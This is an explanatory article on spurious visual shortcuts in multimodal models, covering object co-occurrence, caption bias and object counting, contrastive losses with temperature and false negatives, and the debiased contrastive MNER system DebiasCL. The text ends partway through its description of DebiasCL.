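# Spurious visual shortcuts in multimodal models: object density, hard-sample mining and debiased contrastive losses

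## What are visual shortcuts and contrastive learning?

Multimodal models are machine-learning systems that process images and text together. People use them to search photo collections, write captions and label the content of social media posts. Such a model can score well by following a visual shortcut, which means relying on what pictures usually contain instead of the evidence the task calls for. The corrections researchers have tried include training harder on selected samples and changing the contrastive loss, the objective many of these models use to learn to match pictures to text.

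Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) give a simple example of the failure in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*. They erased the frisbee from a photograph of dogs with a frisbee and used an inpainting model to fill the gap with plausible background. They then used the edited picture to search a collection of captions with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's top two results included a caption about two dogs sharing a frisbee in the snow. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to how often dogs and frisbees appear together in the training data.

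### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and object statistics

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location and ignore their appearance.

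At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). These rules produce the same labels on the training images and on new images with the same layout, but an out-of-distribution test can distinguish them because its data differ from the training data in a known way.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes spurious correlations in data from the shortcuts that models learn from them. It defines a correlation as spurious when it links the correct answer to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on that link. The survey also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the link between waterbirds and water,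 near which they spend more time. Others come from how the data was collected, for example if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. The link between dogs and frisbees is probably of the first kind, so collecting more photographs would not remove it.

Definitions of "spurious" vary. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, requires that the spurious attribute be non-predictive of the class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that this excludes perfect correlations, since a correlation's strength should not decide whether it is spurious. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers use it that way. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises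 to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm.

The task usually settles the matter. A program that guesses what else might be lying around in a park may reasonably infer a frisbee from a dog. A program that has to find a sentence describing the picture may not. For models of images and text, the terms therefore come to this:

- A **shortcut** is a decision rule that works on the training data but rests on something other than the evidence the task is meant to use.
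- A **spurious correlation** is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.
- **Object statistics** are regularities in which objects appear in images, together with what, how often captions name them, and how many there are.

### Hard samples and samples that break a correlation

An image can be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A blurred waterbird on a lake is hard because the bird is unclear, whereas a model that relies on the background will misclassify even a sharp picture of a waterbird in a forest.

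*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that ordinary measures of difficulty, which are typically based on the model's loss or prediction error on each sample, do not distinguish between these two cases. When Fazla and Hashemi removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds images, one widely used score changed significantly for the same birds. With the backgrounds present, an ordinary-looking bird could score as more difficult than an unusual one solely because of its surroundings.

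They also prove, for an idealised model of training, when this happens. Let $\beta^s$ be the strength of the spurious feature (the background), $\beta^c$ the strength of the core feature (the bird) and $\alpha$ the share of training samples that follow the correlation. The condition is

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

If 95% of the samples follow the correlation, the factor in brackets is 0.9, and the background dominates early training once it is about 11% stronger than the bird. If only half do, the factor is zero and the background has no advantage. When the condition holds, samples that follow the correlation have an expected loss below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss from giving two classes equal probability) for a period early in training, while samples that break it have an expected loss above log 2, regardless of how clearly the bird is visible.

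By the end of training, the loss no longer separates samples that follow the correlation from those that don't, but Kumar (2026) found in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that a fixed disturbance of the input flips the network's predictions far more often on the samples that don't. This happens because the network classifies the samples that follow the correlation by one shared rule and fits the others more or less individually. Such a model can have high average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. This is a problem for any method that trains harder on "hard" samples, because it can't tell from a high loss why a sample is hard.

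### Images and texts as vectors

CLIP and similar models have an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that both encoders map into a common space, and that training should bring an image close to its own caption and keep it far from the captions of other images.

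The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, one scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so they scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Image-to-text retrieval computes this number between the picture and every caption in the collection, then returns the captions with the highest scores.

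A high cosine similarity shows that the encoders have placed two items close together, but not why. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP rates as highly similar mainly because the backgrounds match, although the birds differ substantially.

### The standard contrastive loss

Training works on batches of image–text pairs. Each item in turn serves as the anchor, the item under comparison. Its own partner is the positive, and the partners of all the other items in the batch are the negatives. In the notation of Duka, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *TeMo*, the loss for anchor $i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs is

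$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{i,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(c_{i,j}/\tau)},$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and candidate $j$, $c_{i,i}$ is its similarity to the positive, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction is the positive's share of the total. If the positive takes nearly the whole sum, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero. Models of the CLIP type compute the loss once with images as anchors and once with texts as anchors, and average the two.

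A small example with invented similarities shows what the temperature does. The anchor is a photograph of two dogs in the snow, without a frisbee. The batch contains one positive caption and three negatives.

| Caption | Role | Cosine | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs in the snow | positive | 0.6 | 41.9% | 72.7% |
| Two dogs with a frisbee | negative | 0.5 | 34.3% | 26.8% |
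| A horse in a field | negative | 0.1 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| A plate of pasta | negative | −0.2 | 8.5% | 0.02% |

Dividing the four similarities by a temperature of 0.5 gives 1.2, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.72, 1.22 and 0.67, which add up to 7.93. The positive's share is 3.32/7.93 = 0.419, and the loss is −log 0.419 = 0.87. At a temperature of 0.1, the same steps give a loss of 0.32. The similarities are identical in both cases, so the lower loss does not mean a better model.

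Lowering the temperature concentrates training on hard negatives, which are true negatives that the model currently places close to the anchor, without changing which samples enter the batch. Differentiating the loss shows that the push on each negative's similarity equals that negative's share divided by the temperature. When the temperature drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the push rises from 0.69 to 2.68 for the frisbee caption, a hard negative, and falls from 0.17 to 0.002 for the pasta caption. The frisbee caption receives 59% of the total push on negatives at the higher temperature and 98% at the lower.

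No single temperature suits every case. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyzes a batch in which the positive has similarity $C$ and every negative has similarity $-C$. A temperature of 0.25 works acceptably with two candidates, but with sixteen, the same temperature makes the loss keep adjusting similarities that are already almost ideal. In the paper's experiments, the best temperature also differed from task to task.

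The formula depends only on similarities, so any feature that makes the right caption more similar to the image than the other captions are will lower the loss. Suppose that most dog photographs in the training data have captions about frisbees. An encoder can then lower the loss by placing every dog picture near the frisbee captions, without detecting a frisbee. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, argue more generally that the contrastive loss does not always sufficiently guide which features an encoder extracts.

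### Recognising names with the help of an image

Multimodal named entity recognition (MNER) is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling their types with the help of an accompanying image. The image plays a supporting role, whereas in retrieval it is one of the two items being matched. The texts are usually social media posts, which are short and often ambiguous. The common scheme has four types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous.

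An invented tweet might read "Jordan with the Giants at Oracle Park, World Series next". A correct system labels "Jordan" as a person, "Giants" as an organisation, "Oracle Park" as a location and "World Series" as miscellaneous. Based on the text alone, "Jordan" could also be a country, but an attached photograph of a man in a baseball cap would support reading it as a person.

Some systems get this information through an object detector, a separate model that draws boxes around the objects it finds in a picture and gives each box a class name such as "person" or "baseball bat". They can also use its output to count objects, but the detector's mistakes carry over into the count.

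The image can mislead as well. If most training posts with a visible person also contain a person's name, a model may learn to label ambiguous names as persons whenever the detector finds somebody. It would then mislabel "Jordan" as a person in a holiday post with a selfie from Petra. Chen, Aguilar and colleagues (2020), in *Can images help recognize entities?*, analysed existing ways of combining text and images and described cases where adding the image does not improve performance.

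Researchers score MNER systems by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true names that it found. An answer normally counts only if both the extent of the name and its type are right. Suppose a system labels "Jordan" as a location, gets "Giants" and "Oracle Park" right and misses "World Series". Two of its three answers are correct, so precision is 0.67. It found two of four names, so recall is 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

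$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.57.$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. It doesn't measure why an answer was right, so a correct "person" label counts the same whether the model used the sentence or only the presence of a face.

### Two meanings of "bias"

"Removing bias" often means different things in papers on MNER and papers on contrastive learning. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Multimodal Named Entity Recognition via Entity Span Detection*, criticised most earlier systems for ignoring "the bias brought by the visual context". Bias here is something in the input that leads the model to a wrong answer. Work on shortcuts uses the word similarly when it calls spurious correlations "dataset biases". Removing bias in this sense means stopping the model from relying on a spurious feature.

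Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, are concerned with how training draws its negatives. Without labels, the usual practice is to pick them at random from the data, and some of them will in fact match the anchor in meaning. Chuang and colleagues call this sampling bias, and the wrongly chosen items are false negatives. With ten equally common classes, each random negative has a 10% chance of belonging to the anchor's class, so a set of 256 negatives will contain about 26 false ones. (Elsewhere "sampling bias" often means that a whole dataset over- or under-represents some part of the world, which is a different problem again.)

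In the dog example, if the frisbee caption in the table is replaced with "A pair of dogs on a winter walk", taken from another photograph, and the similarity stays at 0.5, the new caption fits the anchor but the loss still treats it as a negative. At the lower temperature, it receives 98% of the pressure pushing negatives away from the anchor. A debiased contrastive loss estimates the contribution of such false negatives and subtracts it.

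Shortcuts and false negatives can occur independently. An encoder can learn to associate dogs with frisbees even when a batch contains only one dog picture and every other caption is a true negative for it. False negatives can also occur in a dataset where dogs and frisbees appear together no more often than chance, because a batch may still contain two pictures of dogs in the snow.

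## Do multimodal models rely on object statistics?

The caption about two dogs sharing a frisbee is only one retrieval error. To show that a model relies on object statistics, researchers have to produce such errors deliberately, ideally by changing one object in a picture and keeping everything else the same. They have tested for reliance on three statistics: which objects appear together, which objects captions name, and how many objects a picture contains.

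### Objects that usually appear together

Kim and colleagues ran their erasure test on MS-COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs with five captions each. They took pictures with objects of at least two classes, chose one class and erased all its objects, along with any other object that lay more than 80% inside the erased region. They accepted an edit if the whole region covered less than 40% of the area of the objects meant to stay and less than 70% of the picture. They filled the gap by inpainting because a blank patch would look unlike the pictures the models had trained on.

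The object decorrelation metric, ODmAP@k, scores the captions that a model retrieves for pictures from which one object class has been erased. A caption is correct if it mentions a class that is still in the picture and doesn't mention the erased one. In one example, the rider has been erased and a horse and a hurdle remain. A caption that mentions "an equestrian" is wrong, and so is one that mentions neither the horse nor the hurdle. At k = 1, the score is the percentage of edited pictures whose top caption is correct. At higher k, it also includes lower-ranked captions.

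Without further training, CLIP scored 58.6 on MS-COCO, so about 41% of its top captions were wrong. The share that named the erased object is at most that high, because the metric combines the two conditions. A model that is generally poor at retrieval will also score low.

The fine-tuning experiment helps separate these causes. Kim and colleagues edited training pictures in the same way and deleted the matching phrase from each caption, so that "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over". They then fine-tuned CLIP, the newer BLIP and the older VSE++ on the original and edited pairs together. The table compares the results with those from training on the original pairs alone. Recall@1 is the percentage of unedited pictures for which the model ranks one of the picture's own captions first.

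| Model and dataset | ODmAP@1, original pairs | ODmAP@1, with edited pairs | Recall@1, original pairs | Recall@1, with edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 59.8 | 70.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| BLIP, MS-COCO | 65.3 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 56.0 | 59.8 | 32.8 | 35.0 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 60.2 | 61.4 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 58.3 | 62.5 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 59.7 | 62.5 | 40.9 | 42.5 |

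The edited pairs raised CLIP's decorrelation score on MS-COCO by 10.3 points but barely changed its ordinary recall. A general improvement in retrieval can't explain the gain, so some of CLIP's errors probably came from the link between objects. The standard recall test alone would not have revealed either the problem or the improvement.

On Flickr30k, CLIP gained only 1.2 points, and at k = 10 its score fell from 48.4 to 47.6. This may be because Flickr30k had proportionally fewer edited pairs, about 3% of the number of original pairs compared with about 8% for MS-COCO. In a separate experiment on MS-COCO, the score rose steeply until this share reached about 10%. Flickr30k also has only four annotated object classes, compared with 80 in MS-COCO, so its edits are coarser.

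A second worry is that a model could have learned to recognise edited pictures, since the test pictures and the edited training pictures went through the same process. Something like this happened when Kim and colleagues wrote the new captions from templates such as "A photo of person and dog". CLIP's score at k = 1 rose to 73.8, but at k = 10 it was only 49.5, against 48.8 with no edited pairs, because the model returned the same captions for many different pictures. They suspect it had learned to match the template's wording to edited pictures. This seems a smaller problem with their usual method. When they filled the gaps in the training pictures with a flat average colour, CLIP still scored 69.1, although such pictures look quite different from the inpainted test pictures.

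### Multimodal language models

CLIP only compares vectors, but a multimodal language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, and its language side might in principle correct a misleading picture. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *SpurLens*. For each target object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposed 32 cues that often appear with it, and filters removed unsuitable ones. An object detector scored every image for each remaining cue. Hosseini and colleagues took the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, then asked the model whether it saw the target, using three versions of the same yes-or-no question.

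They did this once with images that contain the target and once with images that don't. The first set shows how much recognition drops when the objects that usually appear with the target are missing, and the second shows how often the model reports an object that isn't there. The figures below are percentages of "yes" answers on MS-COCO images, averaged over classes.

| Model | Target present, cue present | Target present, cue absent | Target absent, cue present | Target absent, cue absent |
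|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

All five models, including the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from February 2026, did worse without the cue and reported absent objects more often with it. Qwen3.5 has the smallest gaps here, but on a subset of ImageNet, another photograph collection, it reported absent targets in 18.8% of images with the cue, the highest rate of the five. Hosseini and colleagues advise against ranking models by these numbers.

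The method also keeps only the cue with the largest gap for each class, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be above zero even if no cue matters. A comparison with a random baseline indicated that chance alone doesn't explain the results, but a typical cue will have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

In the table, false reports of absent objects are stronger evidence of a shortcut than lower recognition in unusual settings. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses, but the hydrants in unusual places may also have been smaller or partly hidden, which would lower recognition without any shortcut. Size and visibility can't explain a false report, because the object isn't in the picture. When LLaVA reports a bird in a picture of an empty bird feeder, the feeder is the most likely reason.

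Hosseini and colleagues also ran a test similar to the erasure test, deleting the image patches that contained the target before the vision encoder processed them. On MS-COCO, LLaVA still reported the target in 40.0% of images with the cue and 16.4% without it, but never on a fully black image. The outline of the missing patches could have revealed the object, and images with holes are unusual input for any model, but neither explains why the rate was more than twice as high with the cue.

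Changing the question helped little. When Hosseini and colleagues told Qwen2-VL which cue was the most misleading for each class, false reports in images with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but the gap in recognition widened from 6.2 to 8.1 points. Part of the problem comes from the vision encoder. They trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, without a language model, and tested them on HardImageNet, a set of images with strong misleading cues. The classifiers had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, compared with 5.9 for Qwen2-VL.

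*MM-SpuBench* (2024) covers more kinds of shortcut but gives weaker evidence on each. Its 2,400 multiple-choice questions fall into nine types, including background, co-occurring objects, relative size and viewing angle. It uses images that CLIP misclassifies while still ranking the correct class fairly high. For each image, GPT-4V named the features that might have misled CLIP and wrote a question based on them. In an image of a boot in a bathroom, for example, the question places the boot "next to the hygiene products", and one of the wrong answers is a container for liquids.

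On *MM-SpuBench*, GPT-4V answered 85.3% of the questions on co-occurring objects correctly, its best result on any type, compared with 67.6% on relative size and 70.4% on viewing angle. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o also did best on co-occurring objects. These scores don't contradict the results of Hosseini and colleagues, because *MM-SpuBench* has no second version of each image without the misleading objects, so it can't be used to measure how many wrong answers those objects caused. The images were also selected using CLIP's errors, so some are hard for other reasons, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

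### Objects that captions usually name

The objects a model associates with a picture also depend on what people write about it. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates a photograph, CLIP barely recognizes the person beside it. The paper attributes this partly to web captions, which reward an image encoder for focusing on the most conspicuous object.

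Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, studied the cause, which they call information imbalance. A picture contains far more than its caption mentions. For example, a photograph of an old red car in a wet street may have the caption "a car". The image encoder has to produce a vector close to the caption's vector without access to the caption, so it does best by giving most weight to whatever captions are likely to name, usually an object.

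Earlier work had inferred a preference for objects from poor results on attributes such as colour or material. Attribute tasks may simply be harder, so Schrodi and colleagues measured the preference directly in the vectors. For images, their Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD) is

$$\text{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(s_o^+ - s_o^-\right) - \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(s_a^+ - s_a^-\right),$$

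where $O$ is a set of object classes and $A$ a set of attributes. For an object $o$, $s_o^+$ is the average cosine similarity between images that share it and $s_o^-$ the average between images that don't. The terms for attributes work the same way. Suppose two images have an average similarity of 0.80 if they show the same object and 0.50 if they don't, and 0.65 or 0.60 depending on whether they share an attribute. MOAD is then (0.30 − 0.05)/2 = 0.125. A positive value means that objects affect similarity more than attributes do, and a negative value means the opposite.

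Across 98 models of the CLIP type, most had positive values. Models with more training data tended to have smaller ones.

Schrodi and colleagues argue that the bias toward objects comes from how likely a caption is to name something that is in the picture, rather than from how often object words appear in captions. In LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images, they found that attribute words are more frequent than object words. An object can still be more likely to be named than any one attribute, because a picture can have many more attributes than objects. For example, if each picture contains one object and twenty attributes, and captions name the object 90% of the time and each attribute 10% of the time, an average caption has 0.9 object words and 2 attribute words. The object is still by far the most reliable thing for an encoder to represent.

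One test of the argument used images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption lists everything, as in "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue". Five models were each trained on captions that always named one chosen factor, such as the digit or the colour, and added one of the others at random. Each model came to favour the factor that its captions always named. In another experiment, the captions always named the digit, and the bias towards it weakened as they listed more attributes. The images were the same throughout, so the captions must have caused the differences.

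There is less causal evidence for photographs. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on 12 million web images with full, half or quarter captions, but the experiment's main result concerns a different effect, the distance between image and text vectors.

It's also doubtful that the preference for objects is a shortcut. Giving objects more weight is a sensible adaptation to the captions an encoder is trained on. It becomes a shortcut only if the encoder uses the object to predict something else, for instance by labelling a green banana yellow because bananas usually are. If that happened often, models with less object bias should recognise attributes better. Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and attribute recognition. Models better at recognising objects were also better at recognising attributes, whatever their object bias (MOAD).

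The 98 models in this comparison differ in size, architecture and training data, which may hide a modest effect of object bias. A cleaner test would change the captions for one model and measure its accuracy on photographs where the attribute is unusual for the object.

### The number of objects

Captions seldom state how many objects a picture contains, so contrastive training does little to make an encoder represent the number. *CountVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark for counting in videos, summarises two earlier findings about CLIP. The model fails to match pictures to phrases of the form "a photo of N objects" even for small N, and its predicted counts cluster around a few frequent values, whatever the objects are. The first finding could simply reflect an inability to count, but the second looks more like a shortcut because the errors are skewed towards common numbers.

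Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, provide the clearest evidence that models can report a number they have learned instead of the one shown. They altered familiar subjects by one element, so that a puma had five legs or an Adidas logo four stripes, and asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count. All five scored 100% on the unaltered images but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, giving the common-knowledge answer in 75.70% of cases. GPT-5 and Grok 4 behaved similarly.

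The average covers seven kinds of image, and optical illusions raise it. The questions about illusions were yes-or-no, and the models scored 50.87% on them, about the rate of random guessing. Mean accuracy on the other six kinds was 11.4%, and accuracy on animals with an extra leg was 2.12%.

Crowding can hardly explain why the models fail to count five legs. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vision encoders' output, got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time, so the information also reached the models. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell by 40.58 points. The gain in accuracy was only about half as large as that drop, so other wrong answers replaced many of the expected ones, and the models still had trouble counting without the misleading context.

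According to *CounterCount* (2026), many earlier tests used large counts, which makes it hard to tell bias from the difficulty of counting. The paper's 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images contain only small counts. People answered 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones correctly, so a model's errors on them can't easily be explained by the difficulty of the images.

These studies show that models rely on what they know about particular things, such as pumas and logos, which is different from relying on how many objects a scene contains. One experiment by Vo and colleagues comes a little closer to testing the latter. They drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes per cell followed a regular pattern, then altered a single cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers matched the number that the surrounding cells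 implied. The models could not have remembered that number from a famous object, so they must have taken it from the pattern in the picture.

### Crowded images

Object density is the number of detected objects in an image divided by the image's size. Models do worse on high-density images, but most of the evidence is consistent with these images simply being harder.

In *VisualOverload*, Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 150 paintings full of figures and small events, wrote 2,720 questions about them and tested 37 models. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 69.5% of all questions correctly and 19.6% of the hardest ones. The second figure is low partly because a question counted as hard if at most 20% of the models had answered it correctly. o3 reached 94.7% on general questions about the scene, such as whether it is day or night, but no model exceeded 41.7% on counting.

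When the paintings contained many of the objects to be counted, the models mostly undercounted them, and the errors grew with the true count. Some of these errors were refusals, such as "too many objects to count", which Gavrikov and colleagues scored as zero.

Three models also answered the questions without seeing the paintings. They got between 8.8% and 18.1% of the counting questions right, because small numbers are common answers. LLaVA-OneVision, which scored highest, got 30.9% right when it could see the paintings. A model could therefore reach more than half of that score just by knowing which numbers are likely. The comparison doesn't show whether LLaVA-OneVision uses this knowledge when it can see the painting. The benchmark also has no sparse versions of the same paintings, so the effect of density can't be separated from everything else that makes a busy painting hard to read.

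More recent models show the same weakness. *HoloCount* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it covers do well at simple counting, often scoring above 85%, but systematically undercount in dense scenes. The paper suggests that vision encoders can't separate overlapping objects. In a separate test with images that contradict common knowledge, such as a lobster that doesn't have two claws, every model also does significantly worse than on simple counting.

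Synthetic images allow better control. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, placed up to 50 simple shapes on a plain square without any overlap. They then changed one property at a time, such as the colour of the background or the texture of the shapes, and kept the positions fixed. Their measure is the relative error: if a model answers 30 for 40 objects, the error is 0.25. These are the averages for images with plain coloured backgrounds:

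| Number of objects | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | InternVL3-9B | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| 10–19 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| 20–29 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.100 |
| 30–39 | 0.226 | 0.124 | 0.189 | 0.125 |
| 40–50 | 0.451 | 0.170 | 0.253 | 0.201 |

The error rises with the number of objects even though none of them overlap. Texture can have a larger effect than the number of objects. With one prompt, cross-hatched shapes gave errors between 0.36 and 0.80, while shapes with a smooth colour gradient gave errors between 0.06 and 0.15. Both sets had the same numbers of shapes in the same positions, so density can't explain the difference.

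All the images were 512 by 512 pixels, so doubling the number of objects also doubled the density. To separate the effect of number from that of density, Sengupta and colleagues would have had to spread the same number of shapes over a larger image.

Crowding destroys some kinds of information in the encoder but not others. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) used linear probes on computer-generated scenes to test whether CLIP's image vectors record which attribute belongs to which object. The probes were right about 90% of the time with two objects and about 60% with many. On text vectors, their accuracy never fell below 80%. The drop for images is what one would expect if crowded images are hard for the encoder.

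*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a different result for the total number of objects, using a model trained on synthetic scenes with up to 50 objects. A linear probe recovered the correct number from the model's vision encoder with almost no error for scenes of 0 to 120 objects, but the model's written answers went wrong as soon as the number passed 50. The errors arose because the language side had never learned to turn the larger quantities into words, not because the scenes were crowded. The two results are compatible, since an encoder may keep a good estimate of the total while losing track of the individual objects.

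### Telling a density shortcut from difficulty

A model that does worse on crowded images may be using object density to predict the answer because the two were correlated in the training data. Alternatively, the relevant evidence may be harder to find among many objects. A method that gives more weight to crowded images in training has to break that correlation in the first case, while in the second it only gives the model more practice at finding the evidence.

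A shortcut pushes answers towards whatever usually accompanied crowded images in training, so the push would reverse if the training data contained the opposite link. Difficulty lowers accuracy whichever link the data contained.

A direct test would therefore train two copies of the same model. For recognising names in tweets, the first training set could pair pictures with many objects mostly with names of persons, and the second could pair them mostly with names of places. Both copies would label the same ambiguous names twice, once with a sparse picture and once with the same picture plus extra objects. The added objects should be things like bottles or chairs, because extra people would be real evidence for a person's name. The additions shouldn't cover anything relevant or change the picture's size or resolution.

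Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes, in percentage points, in the share of names that the first and second copy label as persons once the objects are there. If the two influences simply add up,

$$\text{shortcut effect} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{shared effect} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}.$$

If the share rises by 30 points in the first copy and falls by 10 in the second, the shortcut effect is 20 points, and a 10-point rise is common to both copies regardless of what each learned about density. If the share rises by 10 points in both, there is no sign of a shortcut. Because crowding can lower accuracy without favouring any label, a researcher would also have to compare accuracy on sparse and crowded pictures.

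Running a linear probe on the encoder's output for crowded images takes less compute than retraining a large model twice. If the probe finds the evidence but the model still answers wrongly, crowding hasn't hidden the evidence, although the probe doesn't show what the model used instead. In tweets, the number of objects in the picture may also differ from the number of names in the text, and a model could learn to use that mismatch.

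None of the counting studies reverses the link between density and the correct answer during training, so a density shortcut remains unproven. The digit experiment by Schrodi and colleagues does run this kind of test for caption mention, but it shows a preference in the vectors, and there is little sign in the 98 real models that this preference leads to wrong answers about attributes. Of the three statistics, only co-occurrence has good support as a shortcut. Models name objects that researchers have erased from pictures, and they report absent objects more often in those objects' usual surroundings. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, training on pairs that break the co-occurrence link made CLIP's captions for edited MS-COCO pictures considerably more accurate.

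## How does mining by object density work?

The objects in a tweet's picture often don't correspond to the names in its text. *Reducing the Bias of Visual Objects in Multimodal Named Entity Recognition* (Xin Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DebiasCL, a system built to cope with this. There may be too many objects, as when a crowded picture accompanies a text with only two names. The objects can also be of the wrong type, as when a picture of a cat accompanies a text about two politicians. DebiasCL addresses the number of objects with extra training on images that have a high object density, and their type with a debiased contrastive loss.

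### Matching objects to names one by one

Both kinds of post cause trouble for systems that link individual objects to individual words. The main earlier system with which Xin Zhang and colleagues compared DebiasCL is UMGF, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Multi-modal Graph Fusion for Named Entity Recognition with Targeted Visual Guidance*. (AAAI Press retracted that paper in October 2025 at its authors' request because parts of the related-work section were too similar to existing literature. The retraction note describes the method and experiments as novel.)

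UMGF first uses a parser to find the noun phrases in a text. A visual grounding tool then searches the image for the part that each phrase describes, and does the same for four general words: "person", "location", "organization" and "misc". UMGF links an object found through a noun phrase to that phrase, and an object found through a general word to every word in the text. In one example, the text mentions a photo of Helmut Kohl and the Brandenburg Gate. The tool finds the gate through its noun phrase but finds Kohl only through the general word "person", so UMGF links him to every word.

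UMGF then updates each word's vector using the objects linked to it:

$$R_x = C_x + \sum_{j} \alpha_j \odot C_{o_j}.$$

Here $C_x$ is the word's vector, $C_{o_j}$ is the vector of linked object $j$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate $\alpha_j$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the entries of the object's vector. UMGF computes each gate separately, so the gates don't have to add up to 1. If every gate entry is 0.3, two objects add the equivalent of 0.6 object vectors, and ten objects add 3.

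A crowded picture can therefore have a large influence on a word even if most of the objects are unrelated to it. In the cat example, neither politician has a matching object, but if a general word picks out the cat, the system links the cat to both names. Training can prevent these errors by teaching the gates to stay nearly closed in such cases, but the model then has to learn to ignore links that it created itself.

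### The parts of DebiasCL

DebiasCL compares the whole picture with the whole text, so it does not need to match each object to a name. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. ResNet, an image-recognition network, turns the picture into visual features. Fusion layers combine the two, so the representation of an ambiguous word such as "Jordan" can use information from the picture.

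A sequence labeller then tags each word. In the usual scheme, it tags "Oracle" as the beginning of a location, "Park" as its continuation, and a word such as "with" as outside any name. The labelling loss measures how far the predicted tags are from the correct ones.

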